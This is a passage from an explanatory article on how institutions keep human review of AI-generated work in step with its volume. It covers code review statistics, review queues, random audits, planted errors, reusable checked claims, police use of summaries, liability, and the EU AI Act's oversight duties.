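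The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of changes that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. People did not review less in total, because there were 310 changes at the end for every 100 in early 2025. On that scale, these rates imply that the number of changes with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

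The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that many defects, incidents and maintenance problems do not lead to reverts. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and undo the change instead of repairing it.

The revert rate can stay stable while the number of faults grows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and developers later notice and revert 40% of them. That makes 20 reverts and leaves 30 faults. If 80 are faulty and developers notice and revert only 25%, there are still 20 reverts, but 60 faults remain. Less human review could lower the share of faults that developers notice, because fewer people would know the code.

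The data on bug fixes are less reassuring than the data on reverts. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

Other organisations have kept up human review better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code changes at 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group with heavily automated work, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers everywhere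 also wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as before, so reviews can become less thorough even when the review rate is stable.

### Why human checking may fall behind

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI produces and what people check to widen. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which are much harder to increase, so more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They point out that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds.

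The supply of people who can check AI outputs well could even shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and AI is taking over much of it. Today's experts also help train their replacements when they record what they know. Companies also have a reason to use unchecked work, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm.

The model assumes that human checking stays laborious, which isn't true everywhere. Reviewers of the proofs about Signal's code can leave nearly all of the text to the proof checker, and the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with less reading. The argument applies best to work that has no proof checker or well-tested narrow tool.

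### Accepting only what reviewers can check

*Flow-by-Flow* starts from the condition that proper review is possible only if reviewers have enough time to give every submission the review it needs. There is evidence that quality suffers when time runs short. When patent examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

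Hiring more reviewers postpones the problem for a fixed time. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers buys

ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years.

Halving the growth rate to 15% instead multiplies the time left by ln 1.3 / ln 1.15, or about 1.9. That adds almost nine years for an institution with ten years left and less than 11 months for one with a year left. *Flow-by-Flow* emphasizes slowing growth, but by its formula, an institution with less than about three years left gains more time from doubling its reviewers.

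The proposal would cap review hours, for instance at 100 a week, and let unfinished work wait. If each submission needs two hours and 80 arrive every week, the reviewers finish 50 a week and the queue grows by 30. After a year, 1,560 submissions are waiting, and a new one has to wait about 31 weeks. This delay is a serious drawback, but everybody can see it, whereas few people would notice if the reviewers spent less time on each submission.

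To keep the queue from growing without end, the institution also has to limit what joins it. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes scoring submissions by features that a program can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. Ordinary submissions would enter the queue directly, but a verified person would have to spend time waiting before an unusually heavy submission, or one beyond their allowance, could join. The proposal uses waiting time instead of a fee because a fee would let rich submitters buy as much review as they liked.

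Nobody has tested this design. In a simulation with assumed values, it postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The effect could fade because AI can also rewrite submissions to score lower, and in most runs the advantage disappeared if this happened within about six years.

### Random audits and planted errors

An institution can estimate how many errors escape by auditing a random sample, even if it has no time to check everything. Suppose an office approves 10,000 documents and then thoroughly checks 200 chosen at random. If six contain a serious error, the best estimate of the error rate is 3%, or 300 documents, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 6%. If none of the 200 contains an error, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

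The precision of an audit depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. An office that checks 200 documents learns its error rate about as precisely whether it has 10,000 documents or 100,000, so audits remain practical as output grows. They remove few errors directly, because 200 documents are only 2% of 10,000. They help if the office acts on the result, for example by rechecking a whole batch or no longer using AI for a task where it often fails.

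The audit sample must be random. If auditors choose documents that look suspicious, they will find more errors per document but learn little about the plausible ones. They also need a better method than the original reviewers used, such as opening every source. Otherwise they will miss the same errors and report an error rate that is too low.

Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests using them periodically to see whether reviewers are getting worse, and setting the workload below the level at which reviewers begin to make more mistakes. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%. If they find 90 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 150 in total, and they missed about 60.

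This estimate assumes that the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. If reviewers caught only 40% of the real errors, 135 escaped. Errors taken from earlier audits would make a more realistic test than invented ones. The office also needs a list of the planted errors so that it can remove any the reviewers miss before anyone uses the documents.

### Reusing checks and correcting later uses

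Many people ask similar questions, so institutions could save time by storing the answers they have checked. Liu and colleagues propose "Knowledge Objects", which record a claim, the evidence for it, the conditions under which it holds and who validated it. In one of their examples, a senior engineer checks an AI's reasoning about software design, and colleagues can later see which parts she has confirmed. People could also correct or reject a stored claim.

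Careful checks are easier to justify when many people reuse an answer. If 20 people rely on the same answer and would each lose an hour to an error, a two-minute check that catches 60% of errors saves time on average when the error rate is above 0.28%. For a single user, the error rate would have to be above 5.6%.

If the check misses an error, all 20 people now receive it marked as approved. Had they each checked the answer independently, at least one would almost certainly have found the mistake, although the others would have benefited only if that person reported it. Claims that many people use therefore deserve a second check by someone else, using a different source. Liu and colleagues' system is an untested proposal, so its effect on errors is unknown.

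A stored claim is also easier to correct, because everyone who opens it later sees the new version. To reach people who have already copied the claim into a report, an institution would have to record who used it as well as who checked it, and notify those users when it changes. Such a record would have helped West Midlands Police, whose false statements about Amsterdam passed from a letter into a later report.

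### Redoing the work or approving it blindly

In research on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) raise a more basic objection to human review. Their paper, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, distinguishes narrow AI, built for one task, from general-purpose AI such as chatbots. A narrow tool might give a face match with a known error rate. The officer then adds context that the tool lacks and decides what to do, without repeating the comparison.

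A chatbot that summarises a case file does analysis the officer would otherwise do. To find an error in the summary, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out from the file. Checking this way saves no time, but without it the officer is approving something they can't judge. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation can't have both the full savings of automation and meaningful oversight.

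They also doubt that police forces can reserve careful review for high-stakes uses. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether somebody needs protection.

Checking a sample answers part of the objection. A police force could have officers redo a random tenth of the summaries from the original files, without seeing the AI's version first, and compare the two. The force would keep most of the time saved and learn how often the summaries contain errors. The other nine-tenths would still go out unchecked, so this is acceptable only if the measured error rate is low enough for the task. Relins and Birks want forces to pause operational use until such evidence exists for each task, and a trial on closed cases could supply some of it without affecting anyone.

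Checking parts of an output also takes less time than redoing it. An officer can confirm a name, a quotation or a football fixture without rewriting the report. But Relins and Birks point out that a text can mislead even if every statement is true, for instance by leaving out relevant evidence. Finding an omission usually requires reading the file.

Liability rules give whoever is liable a reason to pay for checks. Catalini and colleagues want companies to bear the losses their unverified AI systems cause, and expect a market for insuring such losses. Insurers would then have their own reason to demand audits. Liability works only if someone discovers the harm and can trace it to the AI's output, which is unlikely for many private answers. Who is liable also matters, because blaming an officer who has 200 summaries to approve in a day does not make the officer any better able to check them.

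### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

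The Act requires two qualified people to separately confirm any match made by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other systems, Article 14 sets no minimum for coverage or catch rate. *Flow-by-Flow* criticises oversight rules of this kind for specifying what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep pace with the volume. The article's oversight duty also doesn't cover most everyday uses of a chatbot, such as drafting a consultant's report.

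The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.
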